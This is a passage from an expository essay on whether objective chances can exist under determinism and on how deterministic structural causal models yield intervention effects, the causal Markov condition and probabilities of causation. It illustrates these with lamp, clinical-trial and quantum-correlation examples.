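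List and Pivato reject the objection that the micro-state gives the next macro-state a chance of 0 or 1. Micro-states are not events in the macro-level model, so nobody can calculate a macro-level chance conditional on one. They call a probability purely epistemic at a given level if complete information about the past at that level would turn it into 0 or 1. Before someone throws two dice, the probability of a double one is 1/36 even for an observer who knows the whole past at the level of everyday objects. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, the observer may still have a credence of 1/36, but this is purely epistemic, because a look behind the screen would change it to 0 or 1. List and Pivato argue that someone who treats both probabilities as ignorance can't make this distinction.

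A critic can easily make it, since looking behind the screen removes one sort of ignorance and only knowledge of the micro-state would remove the other. The model also doesn't show that the chance must be 1/2. List and Pivato acknowledge that many other values would meet their conditions and that 1/2 is only the most natural choice. That value comes from the lengths of the intervals, and so from a way of weighting the micro-states. As with Norton's dome, an open future doesn't determine the probabilities of its possible outcomes.

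List and Pivato have a stronger argument against incompatibilists, who insist that real chance needs indeterminism at the lowest level. They prove that any indeterministic system could be a coarse description of a deterministic one. The deterministic system's micro-state might contain a "book" recording the system's entire history, past and future, and a "clock" showing which page it has reached. Similarly, any deterministic system could be a coarse description of an indeterministic one. Incompatibilists must therefore accept that people may never know whether any outcome of a die roll has a chance other than 0 or 1.

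In *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, Ismael (2011) reserves the word "chance" for the quantum probabilities of particular events, but defends other objective probabilities that exist even under determinism. These are general probabilities, such as the probability that a baseball hitting a window at 40 miles per hour will break it. They apply to a class of cases and don't change over time, whereas the chance of a particular event does change and is always 0 or 1 once the event is over. Someone must choose a reference class to get from a general probability to a credence about one throw.

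This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Mendel's 3/16 is a general probability for crosses of a certain kind, and incompatibilists can accept it as objective. They need only deny that this particular plant has a chance of 3/16 of producing round green peas.

### Probability as belief only

Edwin Jaynes, who used symmetry to solve the cube problem, thought that people who look for chances in coins and dice mistake their own uncertainty for a property of the object. He called this the mind projection fallacy. For Jaynes, a probability is the degree of belief that logic requires of anyone with given information. Loewer objects that these probabilities would be the same whatever the world was like. In a world where entropy always fell, the principle of indifference would still make it overwhelmingly probable that entropy never falls.

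The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also rejected chances, but had a better account of how people learn from frequencies. Someone's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to them. The sequences heads–heads–tails and tails–heads–heads are then equally probable. De Finetti proved that if credences about an infinite series are exchangeable, the credence in any particular sequence of n results with s heads is

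P(e₁, …, eₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ),

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and μ is a unique set of weights on its values. This is exactly the credence of someone who thinks that the coin has an unknown chance θ of heads on each toss, and who spreads belief over the possible chances according to μ. The person is also certain that the frequency of heads will settle down to some limit, and μ describes their credences about that limit.

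If μ gives equal weight to every value of θ, we get Laplace's calculation. Each sequence of two heads and one tail has probability 1/12, whatever the order, and the probability that the next toss lands heads is then 3/5. Laplace said that each birth in Paris had an unknown probability x of producing a boy. De Finetti's theorem explains how he could learn from the birth registers even if x corresponded to nothing in the world, as long as he regarded the order of the births as irrelevant.

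The theorem doesn't hold exactly for short series. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn containing one red and one blue. Red then blue is as probable as blue then red, so the credences are exchangeable. But an unknown chance of red that is the same on each draw couldn't make two balls of the same colour impossible. For long finite series, the theorem is approximately true.

Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, apply the theorem to medicine. Before a trial, researchers may think "success, failure, success" and "failure, success, success" equally probable. If about 60% of a large number of patients then recover, the weights μ concentrate near 0.6, and a doctor can speak of a 60% chance of success without supposing that this chance is a property of the treatment.

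This shows that researchers can learn from trials without believing in chances, but it doesn't rule out chances. Herrmann makes the same point in reply to a reader's comment. Exchangeability also depends on what people know. A researcher who learns that some patients are 20 and others are 80 will no longer regard them as interchangeable. Laplace's intelligence, which knows every outcome in advance, wouldn't have exchangeable credences.

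Another question is whether exchangeable credences are reasonable. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025), asks what to expect after twenty tosses that alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. Another head seems more likely than a tail, because the pattern might continue. If the ten heads and ten tails had come in a jumbled order, there would be no reason to expect heads. But exchangeability requires the same credence in heads in both cases. Schwarz thinks that reasonable credences leave room for many kinds of pattern, and so lack even the weaker symmetries that de Finetti's followers have proposed.

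He also suggests a repair in which someone gives some credence to a finite list of patterned sequences and otherwise has credences that de Finetti's theorem can represent. This seems right, and it means the theorem describes only part of a person's opinions. It also means that researchers should test whether the order of results matters before they ignore it.

In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) require exchangeability only of someone who already accepts a certain law. Under this law, an infinite series of fair coin tosses must be Martin-Löf random, with equal frequencies of heads and tails. Roughly, a Martin-Löf random series has no pattern that a computer program could detect. The law therefore forbids an endless run of heads, which an ordinary probabilistic law allows but gives a probability of 0.

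Anyone who accepts the law must be certain that the frequency of heads tends to 1/2. If their credences given the law are exchangeable, μ then puts all its weight on θ = 1/2, and the formula gives every sequence of n tosses a probability of (1/2)ⁿ. Their credence in heads on the next toss is therefore 1/2, whatever the earlier results. Barrett and Chen have derived this result, the Principal Principle for such laws, without assuming that credences should follow chances. For a finite series, the principle holds only approximately.

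Such a law could hold in a deterministic world, since the doubling map produces a series like this from any starting number with suitably random digits. Someone who knew all the digits could still predict every result. But Barrett and Chen count evidence as admissible only if it leaves the law's probability for the event unchanged, so they, like Hoefer and Glynn, have to exclude the most informative evidence there is.

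*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains probability without appealing to chances or degrees of belief, and remains neutral on whether the world is deterministic. It treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule for turning that description into a number. The simplification matters even in gambling. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used more information about a roulette wheel than other gamblers had, and it helped them predict results better in casinos.

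Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes someone 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. Carrying it is then worthwhile when the probability of rain is above 1/4. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days she carries the umbrella and on the days she doesn't, her total annoyance will be exactly what she expected. The weather doesn't have to be random for this to hold, but the forecasts do have to be calibrated on those days, which is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

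### Whether smoking would still raise the risk

Suppose that in a deterministic world, 150 of a town's thousand people would get lung cancer if they all smoked, and 10 would if none of them did. These numbers follow from the laws of nature and the state of each person's body and surroundings. Laplace's intelligence could calculate them, and they don't depend on what anyone thinks. "Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer" can therefore be true of the town regardless of anyone's ignorance, even if Jaynes and de Finetti are right that there are no chances.

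People who say that smoking raises a risk usually mean more than that it did so in one town. They expect it to raise the risk in other towns, and think it would have done so for people who were never born. A count in one town could be an accident, so for the wider claim to hold, the hidden factors that make smoking dangerous must be common for some stable reason. Objective probabilities would help here, whether they come from Loewer's best summary or Glynn's laws of the special sciences. Without either, one can still point to Strevens's requirement that the frequencies would have been about the same in other trials.

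Glynn argues that causation needs chances strictly between 0 and 1, even in single cases. Causes tend to raise the chances of their effects, so the chance of cancer given smoking should be higher than the chance given not smoking. But if all chances are 0 or 1, either smoking or not smoking has a chance of 0 for any particular person. A probability conditional on an event of probability 0 is undefined, so the two chances can't be compared, and no cause raises the chance of its effect.

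This argument works only if the comparison uses ordinary conditional probabilities. An intervention on a deterministic mechanism has a definite result even if nobody was ever going to carry it out. Smoking, like the lamp's switch, may raise the probability of its effect from 0 to 1 for some people in the town and make no difference to others.

If Jill lives in a deterministic world, neither 0.15 nor 0.01 is her chance of cancer given her complete state. An incompatibilist will say that her chance of cancer if she smokes is 0 or 1, while Glynn could add that it is 0.15 at a level of description that mentions only her smoking. They should give her the same advice if they know the same things about her.

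## How deterministic mechanisms produce probabilities of effects

Jill's advisers need to know how often smoking would cause lung cancer in people like her, which may differ from how often smokers get it. They can calculate the probability of this effect by writing the deterministic mechanisms as equations and assigning probabilities to the factors the equations leave out.

### Equations, hidden factors and interventions

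A structural causal model has one equation for each variable:

xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents"), and uᵢ for the hidden factors that also help determine it. The model also includes a probability distribution P(u) over all the hidden factors. Pearl gives an example in the first chapter of *Causality*, "Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models". A pavement gets wet if it rains, a sprinkler is on or a water pipe breaks, unless a plastic sheet covers it. Rain and the sprinkler are direct causes in the model, while the pipe and the sheet are hidden factors.

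If no variable causes itself, even indirectly, each hidden state u determines the value of every variable. One can start with the variables that have no causes in the model, work out their values from u, and then move on to their effects.

We represent an intervention by replacing one equation and keeping the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. The gas is on high and the cook has pressed the igniter, so the meat will be well done. If someone sets the flame to low by other means, "flame = low" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas is still on high, because an intervention changes only the variable it sets and whatever depends on that variable.

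This procedure assumes that the other mechanisms keep working as before. Suppose one equation gives the quantity of a product that households buy at each price, and another gives the price that manufacturers charge. If a government fixes the price, the fixed price replaces the second equation. But Pearl notes that households may expect shortages and start hoarding, in which case the first equation no longer holds either. The model would then need a more elaborate equation for what households expect.

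The probability of y after an intervention is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u),

where the sum runs over the hidden states u that yield y once the variable has been set to x. For the lamp from the first section, this gives 0.82 with the switch on and 0.10 with it off, a rise of 0.72.

### When the switch is a sign of the wiring

The probabilities change if people use their lamps more when the wiring is sound. Suppose an inspector finds the switch on in half the flats. The wiring is sound in 95% of the flats with the switch on and in 65% of the others, so it is still sound in 80% of all flats. The second circuit is live in 10% of flats, whatever the state of the switch or the wiring.

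| Switch as found | Wiring sound | Lit as found | Lit if the inspector sets the switch to on | Lit if the inspector sets it to off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.10 |
| Off | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.685 | 0.10 |
| All flats | 0.80 | 0.5275 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

Where the inspector finds the switch on, the lamp is lit with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955. If she turns on the switch in every flat, the probability is the average of 0.955 and 0.685, which is 0.82 as before. Her action replaces the equation for the switch but doesn't change the wiring.

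If she only compared the flats as she found them, she would conclude that the switch raises the probability of light by 0.855 instead of 0.72. She can correct this by checking the wiring. Where it is sound, the lamp is lit with probability 1 if the switch is on and 0.1 if it is off, a difference of 0.9. Where it is faulty, the switch makes no difference. Since 80% of flats have sound wiring, the average difference is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

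### Why make the mechanisms deterministic?

A model could instead specify only that the lamp lights with probability 0.82 when the switch is on and 0.10 when it is off. A Bayesian network combines probabilities like these with a diagram of arrows, giving the probability of each value of a variable given the values of its parents. If the arrows represent direct causes, researchers can also use the network to calculate the effects of interventions. Pearl calls the use of deterministic equations with hidden factors the Laplacian conception, and gives three reasons for preferring it.

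Pearl's first reason is that the Laplacian conception is more general, because deterministic equations can reproduce any stochastic model. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that for every Bayesian network with n variables, some set of such equations with n independent hidden variables gives the same probabilities. For a variable with two values, let u be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the variable be 1 whenever u is at most the probability that the network gives for 1. The lamp would then light when u ≤ 0.82 if the switch is on, and when u ≤ 0.10 if it is off.

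This shows that probabilistic links are always compatible with determinism, but it doesn't show that the Laplacian form is more general. A deterministic equation is a probabilistic link whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a network that included the hidden factors as variables could also reproduce the Laplacian model.

Pearl's second reason is that people think of causes as deterministic, and are surprised by the few quantum experiments that conflict with this intuition. Pearl is trying to explain what people mean by causal claims, so their intuitions are relevant even though they are poor evidence about physics. He argues that every philosophical study of causation has been judged by how well it fits such intuitions.

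His third and best reason is that some ordinary questions, such as how probable it is that one event happened because of another, have no answer in a purely stochastic model. In the construction above, turning the switch on never puts a lamp out. But suppose that the lamp lights when u ≤ 0.82 if the switch is on, and when u > 0.90 if it is off. The probabilities of light are still 0.82 and 0.10, but turning the switch on now puts out every lamp that would have been lit with it off. Both sets of equations give the same Bayesian network, so someone who saw each lamp only once, with its switch in one position, could never tell which set was right.

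### The causal Markov condition

But for many purposes, it doesn't matter which equations are right. Suppose the switch also controls a lamp in the hall. This lamp has its own wiring and its own second circuit, which have the same probabilities as the first lamp's and are independent of them. When the switch is on, each lamp is lit with probability 0.82, and learning that one is lit doesn't change the probability that the other is. This is an instance of the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of its non-effects, the variables it doesn't influence directly or indirectly.

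Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds in any model without causal loops whose hidden factors are independent of one another. The proof can be given in four steps.

1. Trace each variable back through the equations. Because there are no loops, this ends with the variable written as a function of its own hidden factor and those of its direct and indirect causes.
2. Take any variable X, with hidden factor Uₓ. Since Uₓ appears only in X's equation, it can influence other variables only through X. The non-effects of X, which include its direct causes, therefore depend only on other hidden factors.
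3. The hidden factors are all independent, so Uₓ is independent of the non-effects of X taken together.
4. Once the direct causes of X have the values pa, only Uₓ can still vary in the equation x = f(pa, uₓ). Learning the values n of other non-effects doesn't change the probabilities of Uₓ, so it doesn't change the probabilities of X either.

In symbols,

P(x | pa, n) = Σ P(uₓ) = P(x | pa),

where the sum runs over the values of uₓ for which f(pa, uₓ) = x.

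The proof works for any functions and any probabilities of the individual hidden factors. It follows that the probability of a complete set of values is a product with one term per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ).

To calculate the effect of intervening on one variable, we delete that variable's term and set the variable to its new value in the other terms. A researcher who knows which variables directly cause which, and has estimated each of these conditional probabilities, can therefore predict the effect of an intervention without knowing the equations.

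Dependence between the hidden factors can break the condition. Suppose one electrician wired both lamps, and the wiring is either sound in both or faulty in both. With the switch on, each lamp is still lit with probability 0.82. But both are lit with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.802, whereas independence would require 0.82² = 0.6724. With the switch on, seeing one lamp lit raises the probability that the other is lit from 0.82 to about 0.98, even though neither lamp affects the other and the switch is their only direct cause in the model. Adding the shared state of the wiring to the model as a variable restores the condition.

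Selecting cases can also create a dependence. Suppose the switch was originally independent of the second circuit, and a surveyor visits only flats where the first lamp is lit. If the switch is off in one of these flats, the second circuit must be live. If the switch is on, the second circuit is live with probability 0.10/0.82, or about 0.12. The surveyor will find a strong correlation between the switch and the circuit, although neither influences the other.

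Pearl derives the independence of the hidden factors from two assumptions. The first is that the model includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. The second, from Reichenbach, is that two variables are correlated only if one causes the other or they have a common cause. The second assumption has exceptions. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) discusses Elliott Sober's example of bread prices in London and water levels in Venice, which have both been rising since 1800. Knowing one for a given year helps predict the other, although there is no causal link between them.

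### Does the condition need determinism?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes a factory that produces a chemical on 80% of the days it operates and emits a pollutant on those same days. Given that the factory is operating, the probability of both the chemical and the pollutant is 0.8, but if they were independent it would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The causal Markov condition therefore fails in a model where the factory's operation is the only direct cause of each.

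In *The Causal Structure of Reality*, Papineau (2021) endorses the usual reply that the model describes the common cause in too little detail. If the temperature of the vat determined whether the process worked, adding temperature to the model would restore the condition. But Cartwright stipulates that the process is genuinely random, so no further detail about the vat would determine the result. Schurz (2016) regards indeterministic decay as the major counterexample to the idea that common causes make their effects independent.

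Daniel Steel argued in 2005 that the causal Markov condition requires only independence, not determinism. Drouet's *Is determinism more favorable than indeterminism for the causal Markov condition?* examines Steel's example of a "quantum car", which starts with an irreducible probability of 0.85 when the driver turns the key. Steel writes this as an equation by adding a variable that equals 1 with probability 0.85. The car starts if the driver turns the key and this variable is 1. The variable represents the randomness itself instead of an unobserved cause. If all such variables are independent, the proof above works without changes.

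Drouet accepts the mathematics but thinks Steel's claim changes the meaning of "exogenous." The term normally refers to the observable variables that have no causes in the model. Cartwright's factory has only one such variable, whether the factory is operating, so its exogenous variables are trivially independent. The causal Markov condition still fails there, so independence in this sense is not enough unless the system is deterministic.

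The factory doesn't contradict Steel's theorem either. On his approach, one random event determines both the chemical and the pollutant, so the variables that represent the randomness in their two equations are not independent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about terminology. Drouet also compares two systems that are the same except that one has some random links, each with its own hidden term. If all the terms needed for the random system meet the independence requirement, the smaller set needed for the deterministic system must meet it too. The converse is false because the extra terms may depend on the others. Determinism therefore makes the requirement somewhat easier to meet, though Drouet admits this is true only in a narrow sense. It doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met, as the two lamps with shared wiring show.

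### Probability-raising and independent laws

Reichenbach, I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes tried to define causation by correlations alone. As Papineau summarises their shared idea, an earlier X causes a later Y if and only if the two are positively correlated and no still earlier Z accounts for the correlation. On this definition, a falling barometer does not count as a cause of the storm, because the earlier drop in atmospheric pressure accounts for its correlation with the storm.

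This definition takes the order of events in time for granted, so it can't explain why causes come before their effects. It also has trouble when two variables have two common causes, since neither cause alone accounts for the whole correlation. Later versions, including one that Papineau once defended, avoid both problems by using the whole pattern of correlations among many variables.

They still fail when two effects cancel. In an example Papineau takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills cause thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancies, which cause thrombosis too. Suppose the pill directly adds 3 cases per 10,000 women, and pregnancy adds 10 cases per 10,000. If the pill reduces the share of women who become pregnant from 35% to 5%, it also prevents 0.30 × 10 = 3 cases per 10,000. Thrombosis is then equally common among women who take the pill and women who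 don't, even though the pill causes it in some women and prevents it in others. Exact cancellation would be a fluke, so researchers usually assume it doesn't happen, which is called assuming faithfulness. But someone who defines causation as a pattern of correlations has to say cancellation is impossible.

Papineau proposes to define causation by the equations behind the correlations. X causes Y if and only if X is a direct or indirect parent of Y in a loop-free set of deterministic laws whose hidden factors are independent. By this definition, the pill causes thrombosis whether or not its effects cancel.

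Laws written as equations can be rearranged, so the equations alone don't show which variables are causes and which are effects. The independence of the hidden factors is meant to distinguish them. Suppose that parental income and the local tax base are independent, that each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a school's funding is their sum. The same equation can be written as income equals funding minus tax base, which seems to make funding a cause of income. But the tax base, which is the hidden factor in the rearranged equation, is not independent of funding, because it must be 1 if funding is 2 and 0 if funding is 0. The rearranged equation therefore fails Papineau's test.

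The test isn't sufficient, however, because Druzdzel and Simon's construction works with the variables in either order. Let funding be 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Let income be 0 if funding is 0 and 1 if funding is 2, and let a new coin toss determine it if funding is 1. The coin is independent of funding, and each combination of income and funding has the same probability as before.

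Papineau recognises that some sets of equations with independent hidden factors get the direction of causation wrong. He would exclude them because they are not genuine laws, or because they can't be extended to include further variables. In this example, the tax base is correlated with funding but not with income. If funding caused income, we would expect the tax base to be correlated with income too, unless two effects cancelled exactly. This answer is reasonable, but it means independence can distinguish cause from effect only with the help of laws or further variables. Papineau accepts that whether the right variables always exist is an empirical question.

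His analysis also explains why average effects are useful to someone who doesn't know the hidden factors. Suppose that R happens exactly when A and X both happen, or when Y happens, and that A is independent of X and Y. Then

P(R | A) − P(R | not A) = P(X) − P(X and Y).

The right-hand side is the probability that X happens without Y, in which case R happens if A does and not otherwise. For the lamp, with sound wiring as X and a live second circuit as Y, this probability is the 0.72 found earlier.

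Papineau concludes that the difference between the two probabilities measures how likely A is to be decisive. This is true only if A never prevents R, as his formula for R assumes. In the alternative lamp equations, where the switch sometimes puts the lamp out, the difference is also 0.72. But with probability 0.82, turning the switch on lights a lamp that would otherwise have been dark, and with probability 0.10, it puts out a lamp that would otherwise have been lit. A tenant who wants light should turn the switch on under either set of equations. Which set is right matters only when someone asks what the switch did to a particular lamp.

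### Quantum correlations need fine-tuning

The experiments on Bell's theorem are a harder test for causal models. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, start from the independences that experimenters find among the detector settings and results. The settings are independent of each other. Given the setting at one station, the result there is independent of the setting at the other, so nobody can use the particles to send a signal faster than light.

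Wood and Spekkens require a model to be faithful, meaning that these independences follow from its arrows and would hold whatever its probabilities were. If the independences hold only when the probabilities have special values, as in the pill example, the model is fine-tuned. A faithful model can't contain a causal link between the two settings, or between a setting and the distant result. It also can't contain a causal link from one result to the other, because each result is connected to its own setting, and that setting would then be correlated with the distant result.

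The only remaining possibility is a hidden common cause of the two results, with each result also connected to its own setting. But Bell's theorem shows that no model of this kind can match the quantum predictions. Every classical causal model that does match them must therefore be fine-tuned. This includes models with influences faster than light, superdeterministic models, and models in which causes act backwards in time without forming causal loops. Like Bell's theorem, this result holds even if the links are random.

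Fine-tuning can hide an influence completely. Suppose a distant setting s and a hidden factor λ are each 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the result is 1 half the time whatever s is, so someone who sees only the results learns nothing about s. If λ were 1 with probability 0.6, the result would be 1 60% of the time when s is 0 and 40% of the time when s is 1, and an experimenter could send a message by changing s.

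The faster-than-light influences in Bohmian mechanics are hidden in a similar way. They can't carry signals as long as the particles' positions follow |ψ|², but with other distributions they could. The physicist Antony Valentini treats |ψ|² as an equilibrium that particles approach over time, as a gas spreads through a room. This would explain the fine-tuning, and Wood and Spekkens find it less objectionable than assuming the distribution. However, small departures from equilibrium should remain, and someone could in principle use them to send signals faster than light.

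The result leaves anyone who accepts a deterministic model of these experiments with something to explain, but it doesn't refute such models, because faithfulness is a guide to choosing between models and not a law of nature. Papineau, who thinks the world is probably indeterministic, doesn't expect the problem to arise in medicine or the social sciences. Experimenters must carefully isolate entangled particles to see these correlations, and particles elsewhere soon interact with their surroundings. Larger systems therefore show the same patterns of correlation they would if their laws were deterministic and their hidden factors independent.

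## The probability that one event caused another

Turning on the switch raises the probability that the lamp will be lit. Once it is lit, the tenant can then ask whether the switch lit it or the second circuit would have lit it anyway. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that people also ask two kinds of question about aspirin. Before taking one, they want to know whether it will cure their headache, and afterwards they may wonder whether the aspirin stopped it.

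Courts usually have to answer the second kind of question. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) describes a common standard under which a plaintiff should win if it is "more probable than not" that the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action. A judge applying this standard needs the probability of a claim about what would have happened in one particular case. A trial that compares two groups of patients may not be enough to determine that probability.

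### Joe and the clinical trial

In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Pearl imagines a patient called Joe who received a treatment in a very large randomised trial and died. Half the treated patients died, and so did half the untreated ones. What is the probability that Joe would have lived without the treatment?

Let x be 1 if a patient receives the treatment and y be 1 if the patient dies. A coin toss u₁ decides who receives the treatment, so x = u₁. A second hidden factor u₂, independent of the first, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Pearl gives two possible equations for death:

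Model 1: y = u₂

Model 2: y = x u₂ + (1 − x)(1 − u₂)

| u₂ | Probability | Model 1, treated | Model 1, untreated | Model 2, treated | Model 2, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Dies | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| 0 | 1/2 | Lives | Lives | Lives | Dies |

In the first model, the treatment affects nobody. In the second, it kills half the patients and saves the other half. Half of each group dies in both models, so no trial of this kind could distinguish them, however large. But Joe received the treatment and died, so u₂ must have been 1. The probability that he would have lived without the treatment is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

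The same difficulty arises for groups as well as for single patients. Among all the patients who died under treatment, the percentage who would have lived without it is 0% in one model and 100% in the other, and nobody saw how any of these patients would have fared untreated.

When people know the mechanism, they can answer such questions easily. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl describes a gambler who bets on heads and wins a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. Betting on heads doesn't raise the probability of winning, which is 1/2 for either bet. But a gambler who has won knows that the coin landed heads and that a bet on tails would have lost. If the bookmaker had ignored the bets and paid out whenever the coin landed heads, the probabilities would have been the same, but the choice of bet would have made no difference.

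Joe's case is an extreme example of a general problem. Researchers often distinguish three levels of causal question: what we can infer from an observation, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened if things had been different. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers at the two higher levels. Joe's case shows that even a perfect experiment can leave a third-level question unanswered.

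### Computing what would have happened

Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps.

1. Update the hidden factors. Use the evidence e about what happened to replace the probabilities P(u) with P(u | e). Pearl calls this step abduction.
2. Change the equation for the cause. Set the cause to its hypothetical value, as in an intervention.
3. Compute the outcome. Add up P(u | e) over the hidden states in which the changed equations yield that outcome.

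For Joe, the first step leaves only the state in which u₁ and u₂ are both 1. The second step replaces the equation x = u₁ with x = 0. In Model 2, the third step gives y = 0 × 1 + 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so Joe lives.

The second step avoids a contradiction, since u₁ = 1 implies that Joe received the treatment. It also prevents a mistaken inference, as another of Pearl's examples shows. A court orders an execution, the captain gives the signal, two accurate riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. To find out what would have happened if the first rifleman had not fired, Pearl's method changes only the equation for that rifleman, so the court still gives its order, the second rifleman still fires, and the prisoner still dies. Without this step, someone might infer that, because the riflemen always obey, there would have been no order and the second rifleman would not have fired either.

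David Lewis instead judged counterfactuals by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the supposition is true. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world where the button failed would be much more like ours. Lewis replied with detailed rules about which similarities matter most. Pearl doesn't need these rules, because the equations determine what follows from pressing the button. But someone still has to find the right equations, which the doctors in Joe's trial can't do.

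A model without explicit hidden factors can't carry out the first step, because it has no u to update. Suppose a model specifies only that patients die with probability 1/2, treated or untreated. In this model, Joe's death provides no information about whether he would have lived without treatment. The model implies that a new untreated patient has a 1/2 probability of living, but neither of Pearl's models gives that answer for Joe.

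*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) shows that a probabilistic model can give a unique answer if we add certain independence assumptions. For example, if we assume that whether a patient would die with the treatment is independent of whether the same patient would die without it, Joe's probability of living untreated is 1/2. Such assumptions are sometimes realistic, but the analogous one for the lamp would be wrong, because a live second circuit lights it whether the switch is on or off.

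### Four kinds of individual

The hidden state may include thousands of facts about a patient. But if the cause and the effect each either occur or don't, those facts matter here only because they determine whether the effect would occur with the cause and whether it would occur without it. There are therefore four kinds of individual, which the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins described in 1986.

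| Kind | Effect with the cause? | Effect without it? | Share in Joe's Model 1 | Share in Joe's Model 2 | Share of lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always affected | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Never affected | No | No | 1/2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Harmed by the cause | Yes | No | 0 | 1/2 | 0.72 |
| Protected by the cause | No | Yes | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the lamp example, the effect is light, so "harmed" means the lamp is lit only if the switch is on. Epidemiologists often call the four kinds doomed, immune, causal and preventive.

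Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023), in *Sufficient component cause simulations*, explain how hidden factors determine which kind a person is. Suppose exposure causes a disease in anyone with factor U₁, factor U₂ causes it with or without exposure, and lack of exposure causes it in anyone with factor U₃. Exposure harms someone with only U₁ and protects someone with only U₃. Someone with none of the three never gets the disease, and anyone with U₂, or with both U₁ and U₃, always gets it. In the lamp example, sound wiring corresponds to U₁ and a live second circuit to U₂, and nothing corresponds to U₃.

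From a large randomised trial, researchers can learn how often the effect occurs with the cause and how often it occurs without it. The first rate is the share of people who are always affected plus the share whom the cause harms. The second is the share who are always affected plus the share whom the cause protects. If we move one person from the "always" group to the "harmed" group and one from the "never" group to the "protected" group, both rates stay the same. Moving everyone in this way turns Joe's first model into his second.

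This classification treats both of a person's possible outcomes as fixed in advance, so exposure only determines which one we see. In *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (2009), a look back at their earlier work, Greenland and Robins acknowledge that this assumption has often caused dismay. They add that critics have not shown it to give misleading results in any real example.

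### Necessity and sufficiency

Let X be 1 if the cause occurs and Y be 1 if the effect occurs. Let Y₁ be the value Y would have if the cause occurred, and Y₀ the value Y would have if it did not. Pearl defines three probabilities of causation.

The court needs the probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). This is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

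The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. A healthy person thinking of starting to smoke might want to know it.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0), is the share of individuals who would have the effect with the cause but not without it. This is the "harmed" share in the table.

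We can derive an identity that links the three by dividing these individuals into two groups. Those who received the cause also had the effect, so they belong to the cases with X = 1 and Y = 1, and PN is their share of those cases. Those who didn't receive the cause didn't have the effect either, so they belong to the cases with X = 0 and Y = 0, and PS is their share of those. Adding the two groups gives

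PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS.

If there is no confounding, individuals of each kind are equally common among those who receive the cause and those who don't. It follows that

PN = PNS / P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and PS = PNS / P(Y = 0 | X = 0).

For the lamp, PNS is 0.72. With the switch on, the lamp is lit with probability 0.82, so PN = 0.72/0.82, or about 0.88. With the switch off, it is unlit with probability 0.90, so PS = 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. If the switch is on in half the flats, the identity also gives PNS = 0.41 × 0.878 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.72.

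A tenant who finds the lamp dark with the switch off should therefore expect the switch to light it with probability 0.8, not 0.82. The darkness shows that the second circuit is dead, so the lamp will light only if the wiring is sound. This assumes that the wiring and the circuit don't change before she flips the switch. Tian and Pearl think a similar assumption is reasonable for patients' genes and physical characteristics, but less so for economies, where conditions change quickly.

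This assumption would also allow researchers to test claims about Joe. Because half of each group died, PN and PS both equal twice the share of patients whom the treatment harms. So if researchers later treated the untreated patients who had survived, and all of them died, they could conclude that everyone who died under treatment would have lived without it. This works only if the survivors would still respond as they would have during the trial.

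Confounding changes PN and PS even when PNS stays the same. In the inspector's flats from the previous section, people had tended to leave the switch off where the wiring was faulty, so the wiring was sound in 95% of flats with the switch on and 65% of the others. PNS is still 0.72, but PN rises to 0.855/0.955, or about 0.90, and PS falls to 0.585/0.90 = 0.65.

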